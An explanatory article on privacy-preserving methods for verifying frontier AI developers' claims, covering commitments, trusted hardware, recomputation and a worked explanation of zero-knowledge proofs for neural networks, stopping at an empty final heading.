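# What privacy-preserving verification can and cannot establish about frontier AI development

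## The parties, the stages of AI development and the basic tools

Privacy-preserving verification is a set of methods for checking what an AI developer claims about its work while the developer keeps its models, data and code private. It draws on cryptography, security features built into processors, and experience with arms control. Most of the work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A developer might claim that it trained a model with less computing power than an agreed limit, that the model passed a safety test, or that its customers are using the model that passed. An outsider with access to every file and machine log could check many such claims directly. Developers rarely allow this, because a rival with a copy of the model would have the product, and because the logs may contain other people's data.

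The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. For frontier AI, it adds that the check must not compromise the system's security or expose proprietary information. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verification more narrowly, for treaties, as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. The developer, called the "prover" in cryptographic papers, makes a claim and has to support it, and the verifier checks it. Neither definition specifies how sure the verifier has to be, which depends a good deal on who is checking whom.

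### Who checks whom

A customer who buys an AI service sends text to someone else's computers and sees only what comes back. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list ways in which a provider could exploit this. It could run a smaller or more coarsely rounded model than the one it advertises. If the customer has paid for fine-tuning (extra training, often on the customer's own data), the provider could skip part of the data or change the agreed settings. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that testing the finished service cannot confirm that the fine-tuning followed the contract. The provider also wants to protect its model, and the customer wants to protect the prompts and records it has uploaded. The obvious motive for cheating is to save on computing costs, so a provider would probably spend little on hiding it. A check that catches cheating only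 some of the time may therefore be enough to deter it.

Regulators want to know what happens inside AI companies as well as what their services produce. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, as leaving companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while empowering government bodies to verify what the companies say. Outside evaluators do some of the testing, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found them in a weak position, with no uniform rules and possible conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

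In this second relationship, the company wants to protect its model and the details of its infrastructure, while the evaluator wants to protect its test questions, which lose their value once a developer can train on them. Showing the evaluator a flattering selection of evidence is much safer for the company than forging it, because staff can reveal a forgery and a court can demand the company's documents.

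Rival states have considerably more ways to cheat than companies do. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) ask that a verification scheme work even against states determined to conceal non-compliance. Such a state could build a secret data centre, plant a hidden flaw in the chips on which the verifier relies, or frighten whistleblowers into silence. It also has more to lose from openness than a company does. Even the location or number of its chips could reveal something of strategic value, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes. Harack and colleagues call this problem the transparency-security tradeoff. They plan for treaties that have to cover secret uses of AI by armies and intelligence services. Under some agreements, each state would have to demonstrate its own compliance while checking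 the other's.

### How a frontier model is made

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes AI development as a series of stages that often overlap or repeat, and different companies sometimes carry out different stages. Each stage leaves behind something a developer can make a claim about.

In the first stage, data collection, developers gather text, images and other material from across the internet. They remove duplicates, filter out harmful content and try to reduce copyright and privacy violations. For a language model, they then split the text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads and writes.

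In pre-training, the developer feeds this material to a neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is stored as a number called a weight. A language model typically has to predict the next token. When it predicts badly, the training algorithm adjusts the weights a little, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples. Anyone who copies the finished weights and knows the network's layout can run the model. According to Bengio and colleagues, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Some developers own these chips and others rent them from a compute provider, a third party that may know something about the run independently of the developer.

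The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of floating-point numbers, which computers use to represent fractions. A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second for 100 days (8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds), would perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which measures speed, not total work. In this example, a verifier who confused the two would be wrong by a factor of more than 8 million.

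Pre-training produces a base model, and post-training makes it useful. Post-training includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a procedure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. The scores may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from checking whether the answer is right. Because the model must generate many answers to learn from, much of the chips' activity during reinforcement learning resembles ordinary use of a finished model. This makes it harder for a verifier to check a claim that a group of chips does no training.

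During post-training, developers typically alternate between training the model and evaluating it until the results satisfy them. In an evaluation, developers, and sometimes outsiders, give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Because further training changes the model's weights, each evaluation result applies only to the version tested.

The last stage is serving, when the developer makes the model available to users, usually inside a larger system with filters and access to other software. Running a trained model to get an answer is called inference. Many recent models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, which takes more computing. Developers keep updating models after release, so a customer or regulator may be dealing with different weights from the ones an evaluator tested.

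### The basic tools

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash or to find a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore use a hash as a commitment, which fixes the content of a file without revealing it. The developer publishes the hash now and "opens" the commitment later by showing the file.

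Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made such commitments in April 2026. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had found many security flaws in widely used software. Over 99 per cent of them had no fix yet, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead printed 56-character hashes of some of the unpublished documents. They promised to replace each hash with the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the party affected. Anyone can then hash the document and compare the result with the printed hash. A match shows that Anthropic held exactly this document in April. Until the document is released, the hash shows nothing about what the file contains, and Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that the files could be empty.

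A bare hash does a poor job of hiding short, guessable answers, because anyone can hash "yes" and "no" and see which result matches. Developers who commit to such answers therefore add a secret random number before hashing.

For large collections, developers use a Merkle tree. They hash every item, then hash the hashes in pairs, and repeat until a single value remains at the top. That value commits to everything below it. To show that one file out of a million belongs to the collection, the developer reveals the file and about twenty neighbouring hashes (2<sup>20</sup> is roughly a million), and the verifier recomputes the path to the top without seeing the other files.

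Sometimes the developer can never open the commitment, because doing so would reveal the model's weights. The developer can instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic proof that a stated computation on committed data gave a stated result. The proof reveals nothing else about the private data. To produce it, the developer needs the witness, meaning the private values that make the statement true, such as the weights and every intermediate number in the calculation. The verifier needs only the proof and the public part of the statement.

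A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a chip whose contents should be inaccessible even to the machine's operator. The chip can issue an attestation, a signed statement about which code it is running. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) outlines an audit in which safety tests run inside the TEE and outsiders use the attestation to confirm which model was given which test and that nobody altered the results.

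Recomputation is the simplest tool. The verifier repeats part of a recorded computation and checks whether the result matches the record. This requires the real weights and data, so the two sides need a place to run it where neither can steal from the other. Baker and colleagues propose using small clusters of chips that both sides can physically secure.

### What each tool rests on, and how ready it is

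On 17 May 2026 the research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held the AViD workshop (Assurance and Verification of AI Development) in San Francisco, alongside a major academic conference on computer security. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of the event, covers all the main tools. These differ widely in maturity and in what the verifier has to trust. The strongest basis for trust is mathematics, followed by a chip maker's assurances, statistical sampling, and finally instruments and people on site.

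Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics, so the verifier does not have to trust the developer's chips or the people who run them. A false statement passes the check only with negligible probability, a property called soundness, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they appear. The guarantee covers only the exact statement in the proof, and Xia and colleagues stress that this statement has to tie together the model, the input and the computation. Producing a proof takes far longer than the computation itself. *Beyond Training* (2026), which rates methods for overseeing AI in use, puts proofs of inference under "Requires R&D" and found no product among the four vendors it examined. Workshop participants were more hopeful. The gap in speed had narrowed over two years, and they thought real-time proofs for frontier models were increasingly plausible in the coming years.

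With a TEE, the verifier trusts a chip maker's design, manufacturing and care of the secret keys that sign attestations. The hardware is already on sale and runs fast. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current versions offer only limited protection against physical attacks on the chip, and they are typically not practical for the largest models, whose weights occupy several terabytes of memory.

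Recomputation gives statistical assurance. If a developer has falsified a fraction *f* of the steps in a computation and the verifier repeats *n* steps chosen at random, the chance of hitting at least one false step is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 300 repeats, that chance is about 95 per cent if one step in a hundred is false, but 0.03 per cent if one in a million is. Sampling is therefore good at detecting widespread cheating but likely to miss a single well-placed change. Results can also fail to match when the developer is honest, because chips that add the same numbers in a different order may get slightly different answers. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype at the workshop that deals with this problem for inference. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, places statistical proofs of inference among the attempts to avoid the high overhead of cryptography.

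Physical inspection provides the least detailed information. Power meters and network taps (devices that copy the traffic between chips) show how busy a data centre is, but inspectors cannot determine from a meter alone what was being computed. Research on recognising types of activity from power use was at an early stage in May 2026. This category also includes human sources, such as whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. Baker and colleagues think states could set these up sooner than the other layers of verification, but that their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

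This order holds for a computation that the developer has declared, but it shifts when the developer is a state. A chip in a rival's own building, under attack by the rival's best engineers, provides poor evidence, and *AViD Workshop 2026* judges that measurement from outside is likely to resist some kinds of manipulation better. A power meter's coarse readings are also an advantage in that setting, because they reveal few secrets. A proof about one computation, however sound, cannot rule out a second computation in another building.

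The workshop focused mostly on inference, in particular on proving which version of a model is running, which seemed both feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Evidence about training, such as how much computing a run used, was one direction for future research. Many of the methods were "not yet ready to deploy at scale". The organisers' event page, *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), lists as open questions how to detect large training runs that developers do not report, and how to test the verification tools against an opponent who adapts.

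Some of that testing has begun. By August 2026 the hardware firm amodo had reported work on a pilot recomputation system for a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*. It also described a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded red team (a group hired to break the system) controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. Both firms build these tools and benefit if they succeed, so the red team's published failures will be better evidence than either firm's account of its own progress.

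Estimates of how long the rest will take vary widely. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports a range of expert opinion on checks that are built into hardware and strong enough for use between states. At one end is the view that they would take two years and cost tens of millions of dollars, and at the other is the view that they are impossible.

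Political demand for verification has grown. In September 2026, 22 leaders called on UN members to explore an institution that could, among other things, enable verification. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) describe mechanisms that "vary in maturity" and need further research and testing before the two governments could settle on a practical arrangement.

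## Writing a claim so that it can be checked

Developers mostly make claims in ordinary sentences, such as "our model is safe" or "none of our runs exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP". No tool can check such a claim until the developer and the verifier agree on exactly what to check and against which records. amodo calls the general approach "structured transparency", in which the parties define a narrow set of claims for outsiders to check and the developer withholds everything else.

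### Public inputs and a private witness

Cryptographers write a checkable claim as a relation, *R*(*x*, *w*), where *x* is everything that both the developer and the verifier can see, and *w* is the developer's private input, called the witness. *R* is a rule that a computer can apply to any *x* and *w* to get "true" or "false". The developer claims to have a *w* for which *R*(*x*, *w*) is true.

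Suppose a developer wants to show that a single training run stayed below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It kept a log of the run and published a commitment to that log when the run ended. The public input *x* contains the commitment and the limit. The witness *w* contains the log and the secret random number that the developer added before hashing. *R*(*x*, *w*) is true if two conditions hold:

- hashing the log together with the random number gives the published commitment;
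- the operations in the log add up to less than 10<sup>26</sup>.

A passed check shows that the developer has a log that matches the commitment and has a small enough total. The log may still not describe a real training run, and the developer may have done other runs.

The proof must show that the developer has the log. A hash is much shorter than a log, so an enormous number of possible files share any given hash, and some of them almost certainly contain a small total. Proving that such a file exists would therefore be worthless. Cryptographers instead use a stronger form of soundness, in which the developer must "know" a valid witness, as *ZKBoost* (2026) puts it. Nobody has a practical way to find a second file with the same hash, so the log that the developer knows must be the one it committed to.

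Two schemes can go by the same name and use quite different relations. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a "proof of training" for language models. The public input consists of the model's design, a scoring rule, some test texts, a commitment to the weights and a claimed score. The witness consists of the weights and the intermediate values of the calculation. An accepted proof shows that the committed model gets the claimed score on those texts. It shows nothing about how the developer trained the model, because *R* leaves out the training process to keep the computation manageable. In an earlier scheme by Garg and colleagues, *R* requires that running a declared training algorithm on a committed dataset produces the committed model. Of the two, only the earlier scheme would give a regulator information about the training data.

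A verifier should therefore read *R* before the result. This applies to attested hardware and recomputation as much as to zero-knowledge proofs, since in each case a program applies a rule to private data. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) sees using a program as an advantage over human inspectors, because both sides can examine the program "down to the byte" beforehand, whereas nobody can control what an inspector notices and remembers.

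### Four questions for any claim

A verifier can find most of the weak points in a claim by asking four questions:

1. Is it a function of recorded bits?
2. What ties those bits to the physical world?
3. Are the records complete?
4. Does the claim stay true after the check?

**Recorded bits.** A computer can apply *R* only to recorded data, which can include many facts about training. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists dataset versions, training code, settings, random seeds, chip types, start and end times, and the hash of the finished model. In its scheme, a signature binds these records to the model file's hash, so a customer can confirm that the records belong to the file it downloaded.

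The claim "Our model is safe" cannot be checked as written. Someone has to replace it with a specific claim, such as that the model scores below an agreed value on an agreed test. Baker and colleagues warn that technical rules of this kind may not fully capture the policy goal behind them. Claims about intentions cannot be checked this way either and need other kinds of evidence, although some laws refer to intentions. Under California's Senate Bill 53, for example, whether a company is a "frontier developer" can depend on the computing power that it "intends to use" (text from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

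Some claims depend on a person's judgement or a laboratory measurement. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of a company that wants to convince a business partner that its AI-designed drug molecule passes certain laboratory tests, but the molecule's structure is a trade secret. The paper proves that no general method can verify claims of this type in zero knowledge, even if both sides can spend far longer on the check than the original computation took.

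In the argument, a dishonest company picks a molecule at random, claims it passed every test, and otherwise follows the honest procedure. The partner can expose the lie only by having a laboratory test the molecule, which requires knowing its structure. Any procedure that reliably catches the liar would therefore also reveal an honest company's secret. The proof treats the test results as independent random bits, so it doesn't rule out a procedure that works for particular claims with more structure.

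Chiesa and colleagues also found a way around this problem. If the laboratory signs each result, the signed result becomes recorded data, and *R* can include a check of the signature. Experts who grade a model's answers could sign their grades in the same way. The signer still sees the private material, and the verifier has to trust the signer to sign only genuine results.

A commitment fixes a record's content but doesn't show that the record matches what physically happened. A developer could invent a log, commit to it and pass the check described above. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on compute figures that developers reported, and that none had an independent technical mechanism for checking them.

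Records that somebody else made at the time, for their own reasons, are harder to fake. A developer that rents its chips leaves such records with the cloud provider. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes computing each customer's total from allocation logs, billing records and usage metrics:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

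Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the developer achieved. Suppose a hypothetical developer rented 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, for 120 days. The total is about 8.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation and about 1.04 × 10<sup>26</sup> at 50 per cent. Only the second total exceeds 10<sup>26</sup>, but the bill is the same in both cases. A verifier who gets the number of chips and the hours from the provider, but the utilisation from the developer, still relies on the developer for the figure that determines whether the total exceeds 10<sup>26</sup>.

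Harack describes a tighter link, in which the hardware itself produces commitments while the computation runs. The developer later brings its data to a secure data centre that both sides oversee, and the commitments show whether the data are from the original computation. This requires the verifier to trust the hardware that made the commitments.

**Completeness.** *R* applies only to the records in *w*. A Merkle tree can show that a given log belongs to a collection of a thousand logs, but it cannot show that the developer did only a thousand runs. Ansari notes that each cloud provider's records cover only its own machines, and that none cover chips the developer owns and runs on its own premises. A customer could also divide its work among several providers, so *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that the providers would probably need to share information.

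**After the check.** The claim "The model with this hash scored 82" stays true because any change to the weights changes the hash, but "The model we serve scored 82" may become false if the developer changes the model it serves. Claims about compute can also become false. Under California's law, the total for a model includes compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A model with a total of 9.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in March would cross the threshold in June if the developer had used another 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> to modify it by then. Claims that can become false need a date, and the verifier has to repeat the check. Baker and colleagues accordingly assume that verification takes place periodically.

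### "None of our runs exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP"

A developer could have good reason to make this claim. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model by a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, while the EU's threshold is 10<sup>25</sup>. A developer whose models all stay below 10<sup>26</sup> operations avoids the duties that these state laws attach to frontier models.

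The sentence is too loose for that purpose. California's law counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a figure in FLOP may leave out part of the work. The law also sets its threshold per model, while the claim is about runs. If a developer spends 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on one run and then the same number on a second run that starts from the resulting weights, neither run exceeds the limit, but the final model has used 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. To catch this, each run's record has to include the hash of its starting weights, and *R* has to add up the operations from every run in the chain.

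Even after these repairs, the claim combines two statements that need different evidence. The first is that each declared run, together with the runs it built on, stayed within the limit. The developer can support this with records, using one *R*(*x*, *w*) for each run. The second is that no other run exists, which those records do not help establish.

Suppose a developer carries out seven runs but declares only six, leaving out one that used 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The proofs for the six declared runs are all true, and they all pass. An honest developer with only those six runs could send the verifier exactly the same messages, so better cryptography would not help the verifier tell the two developers apart. To rule out a seventh run, the verifier needs evidence from outside the declared records that the declared work accounts for what the known chips were doing and that there are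 no other chips.

The developer can use its own records to support a narrower claim: "Each of the six runs on this list, together with the runs it built on, used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations up to 30 September, according to logs signed by the cloud provider." The sentence is clumsy, but it makes clear that the claim relies on the cloud provider's logs and applies only up to 30 September. It also avoids the word "none", which would cover undeclared runs too.

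### False records and missing records

A developer that broke the limit could falsify the record of the large run or leave the run out. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate problems and identify a third, in which a developer honestly declares something that breaks the rules and hopes nobody notices.

A false record at least gives the verifier something to test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes repeating a declared computation in a data centre that both sides trust. Ideally, the verifier would learn only whether the declaration was correct. But the developer has to put its code, one of its most sensitive assets, in that data centre.

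If the record of a run is missing, the verifier cannot repeat the run. It has to look for other evidence of it, such as chips, electricity use or people who worked on it.

A developer that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected. Baker and colleagues conclude that a scheme's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part. If a verifier would catch 99 per cent of false records but only 20 per cent of missing runs, its chance of catching a determined cheat is about 20 per cent, and better detection of false records would not raise it.

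False records can also help conceal missing ones. A developer that wants to stay under a limit will understate a run, but one that wants to hide a second run on the same chips will overstate the declared run, so that it seems to account for all the hours the chips were busy. A verifier that looks only for suspiciously low totals would miss this. The developer might also split the excess between a false record and an undeclared run, with each part too small to break the rules by itself. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for such cases, for example by setting the threshold for each check at half the overall one.

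### What the answers give away

A zero-knowledge proof hides the witness, but the verifier still learns whether the claim is true, and a series of true-or-false answers can reveal a good deal even if every proof is flawless. Suppose a rival knows only that a run used between zero and 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It asks whether the total is above 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If the answer is no, it asks about 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers narrow it by a factor of 1,024, to a band about 10<sup>23</sup> operations wide.

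This works because the rival chooses each question based on the previous answer. If the two sides instead fix ten evenly spaced thresholds before the first answer, the rival learns only which of eleven parts of the range contains the total. A single question at the legal limit would usually reveal even less. The two sides also have to agree on the type of question, because ten questions about the first ten binary digits of the total would reveal as much as the halving game, even if they were all fixed in advance.

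Repeated checks leak information too. If a verifier compares a model's growing total with the same limit every month, the month the answer changes shows roughly what the total was then. Less frequent checks would reveal less, but a violation could go unnoticed for longer.

Tests of a model's behaviour raise the same problem, and the verifier may have to hide the questions so that the developer cannot train on them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer could still confirm that each test returns only a "pass" or "fail", and that the testing program lets the verifier run the model but not read its individual weights at will.

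The order of steps in *zkLLMPoT* deals with part of this conflict. The auditor first fixes the scoring rule and the range of acceptable scores. The developer then commits to the weights, and the auditor chooses the test texts last. The developer knows from the start what kind of answer it must give, but it cannot adjust the model to suit the test. In the version Liang and colleagues describe, the auditor learns the exact score. If the two sides moved the score from *x* to *w*, and *R* required only that it lie in the agreed range, the auditor would learn only that the model had passed.

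## How a zero-knowledge proof of a neural network works

Most language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of near-identical layers. Each layer multiplies large tables of numbers, called matrices, and applies a few other functions in between. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from the input text to a score for every possible next token. To prove a forward pass, a developer must convince the verifier that it did all this arithmetic correctly, without revealing the numbers. Checking the proof must also take far less work than repeating the calculation.

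The main technique is to turn each table into a formula and ask for the formula's value at a random point. Two different tables almost never give the same value there, so one number can stand in for the whole table. Liang and colleagues describe each step of such a proof, and Xia and colleagues find that most systems for large models follow the same general plan.

### Turning the weights into a committed table

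Chips usually run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results. The proof needs exact arithmetic, so it uses a finite field, which consists of the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 for some prime *p*. Any result outside that range wraps around. The developer converts each weight by multiplying it by a public scale and rounding down. At a scale of 1,000, a weight of 0.7312 becomes 731. A weight of −0.25 becomes *p* − 250, because adding 250 to it gives *p*, which wraps around to 0.

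Multiplying two converted numbers applies the scale twice. For example, 731 × 500 = 365,500 represents 0.3655 at a scale of a million. The developer has to divide by 1,000, round again, and prove that it rounded correctly. Liang and colleagues use a *p* of about 2<sup>255</sup>, which is easily large enough to hold a model's values without unwanted wrapping.

The developer then commits to the converted weights using a polynomial commitment. Like a plain hash, this binds the developer to those weights. It also lets the developer prove the value of the polynomial that encodes them at any chosen point, while keeping the weights secret.

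Liang and colleagues build their commitment from an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. A public list gives one starting point for each position in a row of the table. To commit to a row, the developer multiplies each starting point by the number in that position and adds up the results. The developer also adds a random multiple of one extra point, which protects a guessable row as a secret random number protects a short answer in a hash.

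Next, the developer runs the fixed-point model on the input, records every intermediate value and commits to those as well. The weights and intermediate values make up the witness. The developer can reuse the commitment to the weights in later proofs, but must make new commitments to the intermediate values for each new input.

### Checking a matrix product by sumcheck

Each entry in a matrix product is a sum. Suppose the model multiplies the row (1, 2, 3, 4) by the column (1, 2, 2, 3). The entry is 1×1 + 2×2 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 23. The verifier wants to confirm the 23 without adding up all the terms, since each sum in a real model may have thousands.

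Two binary variables are enough to label the four positions: (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The row then has the formula 1 + 2*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, and the column has the formula 1 + *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>. Each formula gives the right entry at all four positions, but it also has values elsewhere, such as at (3,4). The developer claims that the product of the two formulas,

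*g*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) = (1 + 2*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)(1 + *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>),

adds up to 23 over the four positions. A small field with *p* = 101 will do for this example.

The sumcheck protocol removes one variable in each round. In round one, the developer writes *x*<sub>1</sub> as a variable *t* and adds up *g* over the two possible values of *x*<sub>2</sub>. It sends the verifier the result, *g*(*t*, 0) + *g*(*t*, 1) = 5 + 9*t* + 4*t*<sup>2</sup>. The verifier checks that the values at *t* = 0 and *t* = 1 add up to the claimed total: 5 + 18 = 23. It then picks a random number for *t*, say 3, and computes the formula's value there, which is 68.

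In round two, the developer has to show that *g*(3, 0) + *g*(3, 1) = 68. It sends *g*(3, *t*) = 28 + 11*t* + *t*<sup>2</sup>. The verifier checks that 28 + 40 = 68 and picks another random number, say 4, at which the formula gives 88. The verifier now needs only the values of the row and column formulas at (3, 4), which are 11 and 8. Their product is 88, so the verifier accepts.

Suppose the developer claims 24. The true first formula's values at 0 and 1 add up to 23, so the developer has to send a different formula.

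| Step | True total (23) | False total (24) |
|---|---|---|
| Formula sent in round one | 5 + 9*t* + 4*t*<sup>2</sup> | 6 + 8*t* + 4*t*<sup>2</sup> |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 18 = 23 | 6 + 18 = 24 |
| Value at the random number 3 | 68 | 66 |
| Formula sent in round two | 28 + 11*t* + *t*<sup>2</sup> | 28 + 9*t* + *t*<sup>2</sup> |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 28 + 40 = 68 | 28 + 38 = 66 |
| Value at the random number 4 | 88 | 80 |
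| Final check against 11 × 8 = 88 | accept | reject |

The false claim passes both intermediate checks but fails the last one. The protocol works only if the developer can't predict the verifier's choices. The invented first formula equals the true one at *t* = 1, so a developer who knew the verifier would pick 1 could have answered truthfully in round two, and the verifier would have accepted the false claim of 24.

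Two different formulas of this kind agree at no more than two points, so a cheating prover has at most a 2 in 101 chance of escaping detection in each round, and at most about 4 in 101 overall. In the much larger field that Liang and colleagues use, the overall chance is below 2<sup>−248</sup> even for their longest sumcheck, which has 23 rounds.

A sum of 4,096 terms needs only 12 rounds, because each round halves the number of terms. One sumcheck is enough for all the entries of the matrix product. The verifier picks a random point for the whole output table, and the value there is again a single sum of products.

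### Proving softmax by table lookup

Sumcheck handles addition and multiplication, but a transformer also needs functions such as softmax, which uses exponentials to turn a row of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For these functions, the developer and the verifier use a public table that lists each permitted input with its output. The developer then uses a lookup argument to prove that every input-output pair in its calculation appears in the table.

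A random number *r* first merges each pair into a single value, input + *r* × output. Suppose the merged table contains 5, 8 and 12, and the model used 5, 8 and 5. The developer states that it used 5 twice, 8 once and 12 never. For another random number *β*, the following should hold:

1/(*β*+5) + 1/(*β*+8) + 1/(*β*+5) = 2/(*β*+5) + 1/(*β*+8) + 0/(*β*+12)

If the model had used 6, the left side would contain 1/(*β*+6), and the two sides could be equal only for a few unlucky values of *β*. Both sides are sums, so the developer can use sumcheck to prove their values. The verifier has to build the table itself, since a developer who supplied it could put in any function.

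A single table of exponentials for every possible score would be enormous, so Liang and colleagues split each score into digits and use a small table for each digit. This works because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. For example, *e*<sup>−3.27</sup> = *e*<sup>−3</sup> × *e*<sup>−0.2</sup> × *e*<sup>−0.07</sup>. They ignore the value of digits too small to affect the rounded output and check only that these digits are in the permitted range.

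### Linking the layers and opening the commitments

Separate proofs for each operation don't prove a forward pass, because the developer could give an operation numbers that the previous one didn't produce. The verifier links the proofs by working backwards from the output. The sumcheck for the last layer ends with two values to confirm, like the 11 and the 8 in the example, one for the layer's weights and one for its input. The layer's input is the previous layer's output, so the verifier uses the previous layer's sumcheck to check the input value. It continues until it reaches the input text, which it already has.

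The values still to be checked belong to committed tables, and the developer confirms them by opening the commitments at the random points. In the example, the row's formula gives 11 at (3,4), which equals 6×1 − 8×2 − 9×3 + 12×4. The multipliers 6, −8, −9 and 12 depend only on the point (3,4), so the verifier can compute them.

Adding elliptic-curve commitments together gives a commitment to the sum of the numbers inside them. If each of the four numbers had its own commitment, the verifier could combine the commitments using those multipliers and get a commitment to 11, without seeing any of the numbers. The developer would then prove that the combined commitment contains 11. To save space, Liang and colleagues commit to whole rows of a table instead of to each number, and use another short proof to complete the opening.

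The sumcheck messages need protection too. The formula 5 + 9*t* + 4*t*<sup>2</sup> reveals that the first two terms of the sum add up to 5 and the last two to 18. The developer therefore masks each formula with random values.

To produce a proof that anyone can check later, the developer replaces the verifier's random numbers with hashes of the developer's earlier messages. If the developer changes a message to get a more convenient number, the hash changes unpredictably. The verifier recomputes these hashes, repeats the sumcheck and lookup checks, and accepts only if the layers are consistent with each other and every commitment opening is valid.

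### What an accepted proof certifies

An accepted proof shows that running the declared network with the committed fixed-point weights on the stated input gives the stated result. Liang and colleagues calculate about 127 bits of security for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, so a cheat has roughly a 1 in 2<sup>127</sup> chance of getting a false proof accepted. Almost all of this risk comes from the commitments. The calculation covers the protocol as designed, so it would not reveal a bug in the checking software.

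A verifier should also ask how much of the model the software covers. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) describe one earlier system in *DeepProve* as a partial implementation for a single token and another as limited to components such as softmax. Several of them work for Lagrange Labs and are comparing rivals with their own product, but the difference between partial and complete coverage still matters. Their system produces proofs for whole generated answers from GPT-2 and Gemma 3, two fairly small models. Liang and colleagues timed the operations separately, on made-up data with the right dimensions, and added up the times, which is weaker evidence that a complete proof would run smoothly on a real model.

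### The fixed-point copy and the model that users get

The developer may serve a floating-point model but prove a result about a fixed-point copy. The copy has slightly different weights, rounds intermediate results at different places and uses tables to approximate some functions.

For a score averaged over many tokens, the difference may be small. Liang and colleagues cite a case in which extra training on biomedical text reduced a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, from 1.32 to 0.99. They say changes of this size are much larger than the resolution of their fixed-point numbers. Gailly and colleagues report no significant loss in accuracy.

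Two models with similar average scores can give different answers. Suppose the served model scores two next tokens at 4.1312 and 4.1309 and picks the higher one. A rounding error could reverse their order in the copy. Every later token depends on that choice, so the two answers could be completely different. An honest developer might then be unable to prove the answer its customer received.

A dishonest developer could commit to a well-behaved fixed-point model and serve a different model. The verifier could make this harder by requiring the developer to commit to the served weights too, and to prove that rounding them gives the fixed-point weights. The verifier would still need evidence that the servers use the committed weights. The served and fixed-point models would also still do different arithmetic, and a developer might choose weights that behave well only after rounding.

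Serving the fixed-point model would remove the mismatch, as long as the served model also used the same tables as the proof for softmax and the other functions. Xia and colleagues treat the number format as a design choice and suggest using integers that suit both the chips and the proof. Another option is to prove the floating-point arithmetic directly, including its rounding.

### What proving training adds

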